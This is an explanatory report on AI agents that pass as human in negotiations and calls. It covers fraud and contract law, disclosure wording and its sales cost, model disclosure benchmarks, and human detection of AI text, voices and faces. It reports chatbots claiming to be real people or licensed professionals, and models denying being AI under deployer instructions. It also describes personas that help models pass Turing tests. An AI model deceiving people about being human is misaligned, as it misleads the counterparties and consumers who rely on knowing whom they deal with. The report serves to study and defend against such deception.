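The flat denial easily meets the second part of the test, because the officer's question showed that the lender cared whether the agent was human. In the case of the uncorrected assumption, the remark and the discount show that the lender cared. The lender could also cite the bargaining experiment in which players labeled as AI got worse terms, as evidence that reasonable people take the fact into account. In the routine quote the fact is immaterial, because even a lie about it would have changed nothing.

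### Wire fraud at a fair price

Federal wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent by phone, email or similar means across state or national borders, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving a victim of valuable information needed to make a financial decision is not enough for wire fraud, because that information is not itself the victim's property. A prosecutor therefore could not rely only on the fact that the lender didn't know software was writing.

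In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court again allowed fraud prosecutions for much of the same conduct, under a different theory. A painting company won contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia after promising to buy its supplies from a disadvantaged business. That business only passed along invoices and checks, and kept about $170,000 for doing so. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The company argued that Pennsylvania had received what it paid for. The Court upheld the convictions, ruling that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money through a contract can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause financial loss.

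The flat denial fits that description if the manufacturer planned it. The agent lied to get a $2 million loan, and the fair interest rate is no defense. The lie must also be material, but the Court did not decide which test of materiality applies because the painters had not contested the point. The government itself had proposed requiring that a lie go to the "essence of the bargain", which is stricter than the traditional test. A lie about who negotiated the loan would probably be material under the traditional test but not under the stricter one.

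Several justices seemed uneasy about lies like this. Justice Gorsuch described a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction and then does the job perfectly, and argued that such a lie is not a federal crime because the parents received everything they were promised. Justice Sotomayor wanted to leave such cases undecided, including one in which a developer beats rival bidders by pretending to want the house for a family, then pays in full. The flat denial resembles these lies because the lender gets a sound loan on the agreed terms. Justice Thomas joined the majority but urged lower courts to hold the government to the strict test of materiality.

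A conviction for the flat denial is therefore possible but far from certain. The case would be stronger if the denial also won a discount, because even Gorsuch accepted that lying to get better terms often deprives victims of what they bargained for. An AI posing as a retired chip buyer on a paid call would be a clearer case still, because the fund receives something different from what it bought. The uncorrected assumption is the weakest case, because without a false statement prosecutors usually need a duty to disclose, a misleading half-truth or some active concealment.

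*United States v. Runner* (Calabresi, 2025) applied *Kousisis* to an older form of automated deception. For about two decades, Patrice Runner's company sent letters in the names of psychics, chiefly Maria Duval, a real Frenchwoman who had licensed her name but wrote none of them. A computer combined customers' questionnaire answers with standard text to produce "personal" readings of 16 to 18 pages. The business took in more than $150 million. Runner argued that customers had received the hope and entertainment they wanted, but the appeals court upheld his convictions, relying partly on his lies about who had written the letters. The case is only a partial precedent for a lie about being human, because customers also received cheap trinkets instead of the rare objects he had advertised, and Runner raised materiality too late for the court to consider it.

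### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception without proving fraud, and it need not show intent or a completed loss. Under its long-standing policy, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. Because omissions count, a seller's agent that exploited a consumer's uncorrected assumption that it was human could be deceptive even where a private fraud claim would fail.

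The protection can extend to businesses. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over allegations that they misled business customers about an AI-powered marketing service. But the agency mostly protects buyers from sellers, so it would have little reason to help a lender fooled by a borrower's agent. It has no such authority over banks, though it can pursue other lenders.

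The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, covers only the impersonation of governments and businesses. It prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as one of its officers, employees or agents, and misrepresenting an affiliation with either. The lie must be material and made in commerce. Using a cloned voice to pose as a supplier's finance chief would break the rule, and courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. An AI agent that calls itself "Daniel" and really does negotiate for a manufacturer would not break it, because the agent lies about being human but not about whom it represents. In 2024 the FTC also proposed to cover the impersonation of private individuals, but it had not adopted that extension by the end of 2025. The extension would probably not cover "Daniel" either, because the agent is not impersonating a specific real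 person.

Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed FTC policy statement warning companies that altering a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could deceive consumers. The warning is unlikely to cover state-required notices that a caller is an AI, since a truthful notice could hardly deceive consumers.

### Whether the contract stands

The argument that no contract was formed because "Daniel" was software almost always fails. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent. Trellis' *Automated Transaction Contracts Terms* gives Ohio's version, under which two electronic agents can bind their owners "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Hiding the software doesn't change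 this, so the lender has to find a reason to cancel the contract.

The law on undisclosed principals is a useful comparison. Under section 6.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human agent can make a binding contract for a principal whose existence the other side never suspects. Buyers of land often use this rule so that sellers don't raise the price when they hear that a large developer is interested. Under section 6.11, however, the other side may cancel if the agent falsely denies acting for anyone and the principal or agent had notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal.

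The rule doesn't directly apply to the loan, because the lender knows who is borrowing and the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. But its two conditions would work well for undisclosed AI agents too. A lender could cancel if it had announced that it would not negotiate with software and was then flatly told that it wasn't, but not if it had merely assumed it was dealing with a person. The rule would apply as written if an AI agent claimed to be an investor buying for himself when it was buying for a rival the seller had refused to deal with.

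Mistaken identity has harsher consequences. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), a fraudster used a stolen driving license to obtain a car on credit in the name of a real man, Mr. Patel, and then sold it to Norman Hudson, who knew nothing of the fraud. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the finance company had meant to contract only with the man named in the written agreement. The contract was therefore void, meaning that it had never existed, and Hudson was liable to the company for the car. If the contract had been voidable, meaning valid until the company canceled it, Hudson could have kept the car. When people deal face to face, English courts presume that each means to deal with the person present. The dissenting judges questioned how the distinction between face-to-face and written dealings could work for phone or video calls. Cloned voices and faces have since made that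 question more practical.

An invented human is different from a stolen identity. In *King's Norton Metal v Edridge* (1897), a fraudster ordered wire under the letterhead of a firm that did not exist. The court held that the seller had intended to deal with whoever wrote the letter, so the contract was voidable, not void. A lender that deals with a fictitious Daniel likewise intends to lend to the manufacturer, and is mistaken only about whether the negotiator is human. In American sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code generally protects an honest later buyer even if the fraudster impersonated a real person.

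### Whose knowledge counts

Contract law often depends on what a party knew, which is hard to determine when a program made the deal. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. In April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing passwords. Its own trading program stopped receiving outside prices, and orders on the exchange became scarce. The trading firm B2C2 had set its software to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether if it could not find enough orders to calculate a price. When Quoine's system closed out some customers' positions, it bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

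A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was fundamentally mistaken about its terms. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked to what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Since he had not known of any such mistake or tried to exploit one, B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would at once have recognized a fundamental mistake.

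The majority's approach suits software that follows fixed rules but works badly for a language model, because nobody writes the particular rule that leads it to accept an offer. Suppose the loan officer types 0.8% when he means 8%, and the agent accepts within a second. A human borrower would have noticed the slip and could not have held the lender to it. If only human knowledge counts, a company could profit from an obvious error by leaving the negotiation to an AI agent, a result that Mance's test avoids.

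The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers a partial remedy. Someone who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent may undo it if the agent gave no opportunity to correct it and the person acts promptly and has not benefited from the error. But the officer cannot invoke this right if he thinks Daniel is a person.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, deals with the opposite error. It covers unpredictable systems as well as rule-following ones. It treats an automated system's acts as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself change this. Under an optional article, however, the other side may not rely on an act if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user did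 not expect it.

If the manufacturer's agent accepted 28% instead of 8%, the manufacturer would need to rely on that article, and its concealment of the agent would weaken its defense. A lender that knew it was dealing with software should suspect a malfunction, but one that believed it was dealing with an experienced finance manager might suppose that the company was desperate for cash.

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and it leaves any duty to disclose the use of automated systems to other laws. In the meantime, businesses can set their own rules by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

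### Cases about AI that passed as human

No decision or completed enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 appears to address whether an AI agent passing as human in a commercial negotiation amounts to fraud or allows the other side to cancel the contract. The closest cases concern chatbots that consumers talk to for company or advice.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide alleged that the company's chatbot characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claim under the state's deceptive practices law to proceed. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling was not a finding of deception. TechTarget (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company settled multiple lawsuits over harm to young users.

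State governments have since sued the same company. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case as the first state action against an AI chatbot and notes that the complaint cites the chatbot's human-like design. Pennsylvania sued in May under its medical licensing rules. According to Michigan Public (2026), the company's chatbots had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, and one allegedly gave a fake license number. The law firm Dechert explains that the company's defense is that users cannot reasonably rely on a conversation they have been told is fictional. That defense would be much weaker for an agent that negotiates real contracts. A bill that New York's state senate passed in May would also stop operators of certain chatbots from escaping liability merely by disclosing that the chatbot is not human.

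In its case against Perplexity, Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish Perplexity's shopping agent from a human customer, though its terms require AI agents to identify themselves (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). A district court temporarily barred the agent from customers' accounts in March, but an appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. The judges held that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through the agent (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Amazon had relied on laws against unauthorized computer access (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), so the appeals court did not have to decide whether an agent that hides what it is deceives anyone.

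Prosecutors have also brought a fraud case over the reverse claim, that AI was doing work actually done by humans. In April 2025 they charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing much of the work. On the prosecutors' theory, whether a human or a machine does a job can be material to someone paying for it.

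### Whether existing law is enough

One can argue that these laws make a special disclosure duty unnecessary. They punish only lies that matter, and they don't depend on a definition of AI that will be out of date in a few years. A compulsory notice would help nobody in the routine quote. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wants governments to enforce their laws "regardless of what technology is used to break them" (*CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws*, 2026). He was supporting one lawsuit, not opposing new rules, but the principle fits the argument.

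The main objection is that these laws act only after the harm, and only if someone discovers the deception. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, reports FTC figures on fraud against Americans aged 60 and over. Victims reported losing $3 billion in 2025, but the agency estimates the true total at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, so reports captured between 2.5% and 22% of the losses. Many of the victims who did not report presumably knew they had lost money. A lender that gave Daniel a discount has even less chance of a remedy, because its loan performs normally. Even if it discovered the deception, a lawsuit could easily cost more than the $5,000 a year at stake.

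A disclosure duty cannot solve the problem of discovery either, since someone willing to commit fraud can ignore it. But it lets honest companies know what they must do before the conversation starts, and enforcers don't have to prove materiality, intent and loss. It helps most when someone wrongly assumes they are dealing with a human and nobody corrects them, which is where existing law is weakest. Where no such statute applies, a lender can get some of the same protection by asking in writing whether an AI agent is negotiating and making the answer a term of the contract. A false answer is then a breach as well as a misrepresentation.

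## How an AI agent should identify itself to people

A lender only has to ask that question if the borrower's agent hasn't already answered it. Whoever deploys an agent decides when it discloses that it is AI, in what medium, how often, and what it reveals about its principal. Statutes dictate some of these choices, mainly timing, but leave most of the wording to the deployer.

### When, how often and to whom

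An agent that discloses only on request depends on people asking, and most don't ask plainly. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" Some people asked about the other party's life or requested a video call, and 37% of the replies made no open attempt to find out. Direct questions were rarest in the scenarios that involved deception. Participants were told to find out, so people on ordinary calls, who may suspect nothing, probably ask even less often. The agent should therefore disclose at the start and answer truthfully when someone asks.

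The notice should come in the same medium as the conversation, because someone who answers a phone never sees the caller's terms and conditions. In a chat, a label can stay on the screen throughout, but a listener may miss or forget a spoken notice. If the call leads to a commitment, the agent can repeat the notice just before the other person agrees, when a mistaken belief does the most harm.

An opening notice can also go to a machine. *FEND* (2026) classified 1,000 calls sampled at random from one company's outbound voice agent. A person answered 48.1% of them and voicemail answered 44.6%. Another AI system answered 6.9%, mostly because consumers now use software to screen their calls. A screening assistant may pass the call to its owner after the notice has played, so the owner joins without having heard it. The agent should therefore repeat the notice whenever a new person starts listening,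 as the European Commission also expects.

Naming the principal gives the other side someone to check and, if necessary, to sue. It probably won't lead to better treatment, judging by Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game.

Telling people what an AI agent is trying to do may matter as much as telling them it is AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested different notices on people in the UK in late July, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect. One was an "AI-generated" label with a banner that stayed up during the chat. Another disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and this made it less persuasive. A sales agent that says only that it is AI hasn't told people it is trying to persuade them, which is the fact that would put them on guard.

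### Wording for a call, a chat and a meeting

The companies in these examples are invented.

| Setting | Wording | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | "Hello, I'm an AI agent, not a person, calling for Harrow Lane Credit to sell a business credit line. I'd like to record this call. Is that all right?" | Whether the agent can commit the lender to a rate, and whether it really works for Harrow Lane |
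| Chat | A permanent label, "AI agent for Dunmore Castings", and a first message: "I'm an AI agent negotiating a loan for Dunmore Castings. Its finance director must approve any agreement." | Whether a person reads or edits the messages before they go out |
| Video meeting | "I'm an AI interviewer working for Pell Street Capital. My face and voice are computer-generated. The fund's analysts will receive a transcript." | Whether an analyst is also watching live, and whether the software's supplier keeps the recording |

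The disclosure should include the words "not a person" because many companies describe services with human staff as "AI-powered". A listener who hears only "this call uses AI" could reasonably conclude that a human is speaking while software takes notes. The disclosure should also come before the company's name and the sales pitch, because some people hang up within seconds.

None of these sentences is proof, because a fraudster's agent can claim to call for Harrow Lane just as easily as the lender's own agent can. The recipient could check the claim only with something like a signed machine-readable identification.

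Wording that seems clear to the company may still confuse the people it calls. The company can test this cheaply by contacting a few dozen of them afterwards and asking who or what phoned, and on whose behalf. If a quarter of them say the caller was human, the notice isn't working.

### What early disclosure costs the seller

The best-known evidence that disclosure loses sales comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*. A financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured sales call offering to renew their loans. The researchers randomly assigned customers to six conditions, with either human workers or a voice chatbot making the call. The chatbot disclosed what it was at the beginning, after the conversation, after the purchase, or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a release from the journal's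 publisher, INFORMS.

In *Frontiers*, the undisclosed chatbot sold loans by phone as well as proficient workers did and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The finding held after the researchers allowed for customers who hung up or didn't respond.

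The loss was smaller when disclosure came later or when the customer had prior experience with AI. The effect of timing is unsurprising, since a notice given after the purchase can't affect the decision to buy. Such a notice is also of little use to the customer and would break the EU's timing rule.

A lender has a financial incentive not to disclose that its agent is an AI. Suppose an agent that doesn't disclose this sells 500 renewals in 10,000 calls, and each renewal earns the lender $200. That agent brings in $100,000, while one that discloses at the start brings in about $20,000. A lender that discloses also loses customers to competitors that don't. A lender that wants to be honest would therefore benefit from a disclosure rule that binds all lenders, provided that someone enforces it.

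That calculation uses a 2019 result, though, and the size of the effect today is uncertain. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, report a similar experiment in which a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words raised the probability that drivers were willing to accept an order by more than 10%, and they still helped when the chatbot disclosed what it was. The much smaller effect of disclosure is encouraging, but responding to a dispatcher is a less serious decision than taking a loan. The paper's manuscript number dates from 2022, so its chatbot was probably well behind current voice agents.

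Saying "um" just after a clear notice that the speaker is an AI deceives nobody, but twenty minutes of such fillers may lead a listener to forget what the notice said.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a more recent trial, conducted by text, of a sales agent called Javo that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with the sites' own staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a human. So an agent that discloses what it is can match human sellers in at least some settings. But Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, and the trial had no undisclosed agent for comparison. The customers had also come to the website themselves, unlike people who receive a cold call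 about a loan.

Disclosure may also get blamed for losses that have another cause. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers collecting late payments for a Chinese lender. After five days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers. Humans then took over the AI's cases and narrowed the gap to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also slightly more likely to pay late in later months. The experiment did not test disclosure notices, and much of its data comes from around 2021. Still, it suggests that a company should count more than the first day's results when it estimates the gain from using an AI caller, whether or not the caller discloses that it is an AI.

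No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2019 comparison with a voice agent built on a current language model. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes an experiment with more than 70,000 job applicants, but its AI interviewer disclosed that it was an AI in every interview. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered trial of whether a phone agent does better when it explains why the company is using AI. The disclosure penalty is probably smaller than 80% now, because experience with AI reduced it in the 2019 experiment and far more people have that experience today. It is unlikely to have disappeared for unsolicited sales calls.

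### What model makers and vendors require

A company that rents a model also accepts the maker's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its models to create fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human, and it lists "bots that claim to be human" as an example of deceptive activity. If the AI gives someone personal investment advice or helps decide on their loan, the company must also tell that person that AI was involved and have a qualified human review the result first. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* explained that these high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses. The ban on claiming to be human has no such limit, so it would cover the agent that lied to the loan officer.

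OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban deceit, fraud and impersonation. They also forbid customers to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials, so an agent could not introduce itself as a chartered accountant. They contain no general requirement to disclose that an agent is AI. OpenAI's *Service terms* are stricter for some products. For example, customers who use Prompt-to-Voice to create a synthetic voice must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

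The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy barred people from deceptively claiming that generated content was solely human work. All three companies thus prohibit at least some lies about being human, but their general rules are much less clear about an agent that says nothing and lets the listener assume it is human.

Companies that sell finished voice agents can make disclosure the default. Grok Bot's users can't switch its disclosure off, while CALL-E's users can reword theirs. Zeeg's *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026), published the day after the EU duty took effect, says the company's new phone agents come with a prewritten AI notice at the start of the call. Customers can edit the notice, though the editing screen explains why it matters. A default like this will get disclosure from companies that never thought about it, but a company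 that has read about the 80% loss can still delete the notice.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI, either to their users or to third parties. Disclosure to third parties matters more here, because a person who gets a call from an agent may not know it is AI, while its user normally does. Public information was missing for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related fields, so outsiders often can't check what an agent does without testing it. Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could change how most of the market behaves if they required agents to say they are AI at the start of an interaction and were willing to enforce that term.

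### Whether the model will tell the truth

A fixed opening does not determine how the model replies when someone later asks whether it is human. *RealityTest* tested 17 text models and 6 speech models with direct questions from real people. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, under instructions that did not mention disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and the speech models in 10% to 57%.

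| Text model | Share of direct questions that led to disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |

The remaining answers include evasive replies as well as claims to be human, because the benchmark counts both as failures. Newer models may behave differently. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 shows that a maker's name is a poor guide to whether a model will disclose that it is an AI. Google's models were among the least likely to do so, although Google's calling feature identifies itself at the start of a call. A company should test separately whether its agent identifies itself at the start of a conversation and whether it does so when asked directly.

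The wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model did. The models were also less likely to disclose that they were AI in scams and other deceptive scenarios, where people most needed to know, than in customer service.

The deployer's instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers varied the instructions they gave to the three best models of each type. With no role to play, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases, and with a role in 52% to 78%. "Always stay in character" lowered the rate further. Adding "Never say you are AI" reduced it to between 3% and 27%, so an owner can apparently get an agent to hide what it is with one sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5% with this instruction.

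Owners can also get this result by accident. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the identities of human professionals. The questions were less direct, beginning with how the model had acquired its knowledge. When given no profession, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. They did so in 60.1% of answers as a financial advisor and 24.0% as a neurosurgeon. For the financial advisor, the rate on the first question alone was 35.4%. Some models made up medical training. The study used only one description per profession, and the neurosurgeon's was grander, so the wording may explain the difference between the two. Larger models were not reliably more likely to acknowledge being AI.

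Diep then tested whether added instructions would make models with the surgeon persona disclose that they were AI. Telling them to prioritize honesty raised the disclosure rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%. The more specific instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Deployers should therefore explicitly instruct an agent to answer honestly when asked what it is, rather than rely on a general instruction to be honest.

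Even so, a third of the answers contained no disclosure. It would be unwise to leave the opening notice to the model when ordinary software can play a fixed recording or display a fixed sentence. Later in the conversation, a separate program could detect doubts about whether the speaker is human and insert a standard reply. *RealityTest*'s published collection includes 573 direct written questions in five languages, which a company can put to its own agent with its own instructions in place. Testing the model without those instructions would make disclosure look much more reliable.

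These results suggest that a counterparty that admits to being an AI nearly always is one, but a denial or a change of subject is weak evidence that the counterparty is human.

### How disclosure fails in practice

Someone who reviews an agent should listen to recordings and read its instructions, since a written policy can look fine while the notice fails to reach anyone. Some failures leave recognizable traces:

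- The notice reaches only the account holder. The product's website and terms describe it as AI, but the recording contains no notice to the person who answers.
- A machine hears the notice. The transcript shows it going to voicemail or a screening assistant, and a new voice joins later without hearing it.
- A human name and job title undo the notice. The listener says something like "You must be busy today, Daniel", and the agent plays along.
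- Software takes over from a human midway. The system's log shows a new sender, but the customer sees the same name and picture and gets no second notice.
- The owner has edited the notice. The current opening no longer matches the vendor's default, or now mentions only an "assistant".
- The owner has told the agent to deny being AI. The sentence is in its instructions, or test callers get evasions however they phrase the question.

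The name is the hardest of these to judge. *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realize that "Daniel", a caller who wanted to discuss property, was not a person. By the host's account, the agent did not at first disclose that it was AI or that it was recording. The interviewer "Anna" also had a human name, but began each interview by saying it was an AI. A first name after a clear notice is probably harmless, but "Daniel Reed, senior credit manager" implies a career, a license and a person who could be held responsible. A product name would avoid the problem without any drawback.

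A handover between a human and an AI agent is easy to miss because each part of the conversation may look proper on its own. Suppose a salesperson greets a client, answers two questions in a chat window and then leaves an AI agent to negotiate the price. The client started with a human and has no reason to ask whether they are still talking to one. Google's early calling feature announced when its user took over from the AI, and an announcement is more important when an AI takes over from a human. The agent should say that it is an AI before it says anything else, and the name and picture in the chat should change when it takes over. The client should also be told if the salesperson returns to approve the deal, because only then is a human there to hear an objection.

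## Detecting a machine that does not identify itself

Some owners tell their agents to deny being AI, and others leave out the disclosure notice. Counterparties then have to find out for themselves whether they are dealing with a human, by paying attention, asking questions or running detection software.

Any such check can miss machines or wrongly flag humans. Its sensitivity is the share of machines it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of humans it flags. A single accuracy figure can hide either kind of error. A lender that hung up on every caller would have perfect sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 100%.

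### Judging a conversation in text

In a three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which one is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test with 126 students and 158 people from an online panel, in a study released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that, after five-minute chats, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%, which UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes as statistically indistinguishable from the humans.

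Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, judges picked them as the human only 36% and 38% of the time. An owner who wants an agent to pass as human can easily write such a persona, so the higher figures are the relevant ones here. In a repeat with 205 new participants and a longer chat of 15 minutes, GPT-5 with a persona still passed as the human 59% of the time. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones probably do at least as well.

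Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish text than English. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2. Of these judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were unsure. The judges did worst when they relied on language. They took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a person, and were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they considered what language models can and can't do, though that result is based on only 24 rounds of questions.

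The judges in both experiments knew that exactly one of the two parties was a machine, and finding it was their only task. A loan officer reading emails has neither advantage. But the officer can ask substantive questions, which five minutes of small talk with a stranger hardly allows. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The San Diego students also did slightly better than the online panel, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. An expert network might therefore detect more machines by having someone who once did the same job conduct the screening interview. The gain may be small, since questions about personal experience helped the Finnish judges only a little.

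### Judging a voice

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far. In an online game, 1,768 people heard English clips from 138 voice systems, mixed with real recordings, and made 35,532 judgments. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar study in 2021. But they mistook 35.9% of the real recordings for fakes, up from 27.3% in the earlier study.

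Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. That seems plausible, although the two studies used different fakes, and people who choose to play a detection game may be warier than people answering the phone. Although the average was stable, listeners caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial voice services, which anyone can rent, and did much better on older kinds of system.

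Cloned voices are even harder to detect. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in September 2025, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human. They were better at detecting AI voices that did not copy a particular person.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell AI voices from human ones reading the opening lines of scam calls. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners labeled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI. They listened for pauses, "um" and emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the AI and human scripts. Participants gave many of their wrong answers with moderate or high confidence. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the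 exact percentage means little, but the misplaced confidence fits the other evidence.

Listeners are better at telling a synthetic voice from a human one when they can compare it with a real voice or hear it in a conversation. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners an actor and a commercial voice system speaking the same words over a simulated phone line. Listeners who were asked which sounded more like a real person chose the system in 19% of trials. Another group, asked which they would rather talk to, chose it in 36%. Some people may therefore prefer a voice that sounds less human, so a pleasant call is not evidence that the caller is a person. Someone answering a phone would probably do worse than these listeners, because they have no actor to compare the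 caller with.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine AI voice systems. Another 397 people then listened to the dialogues and made 2,968 judgments. They judged the AI systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged the real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The machines sounded artificial mainly because of how they spoke rather than what they said. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they lacked breaths, fillers and vague expressions such as "probably".

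The judgments date from before mid-September 2025, however, and companies such as CALL-E's maker have since worked on such weaknesses. The listeners also only overheard each conversation, and a person who is negotiating has less attention to spare for cues such as the other party's breathing.

Practice helps people detect synthetic speech only a little, at best. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the right answer after every clip, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their answers. Companies therefore can't count on a half-day course to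 enable staff to catch cloned voices.

### Whether a voice is synthetic, and whose it is

Judging whether software generated a voice is a separate task from judging whose voice it is. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Participants thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

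Separate software tools check who is speaking and whether the voice is synthetic. A speaker-verification system compares a voice with earlier recordings of the named person. A synthetic-speech detector looks for traces that voice generators leave, whoever the voice resembles. A good clone of a finance chief's voice may pass verification and still trigger a detector. A skilled human mimic could deceive the listener even though the detector correctly identified the voice as human. The comedian Jordan Peele's well-known video of Barack Obama combined AI-altered pictures with Peele's own vocal impression.

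A treasurer who gets a call ordering a payment mainly needs to know whether the finance chief is giving the order. On a paid expert call, there is usually no earlier recording of the expert to compare with the voice, so a detector can at most show that the voice came from a machine.

### Judging a face

People are no better at judging current video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and mixed them with real clips and older deepfakes. About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two collections made with earlier methods. They wrongly flagged 24.0% of the real clips as fake.

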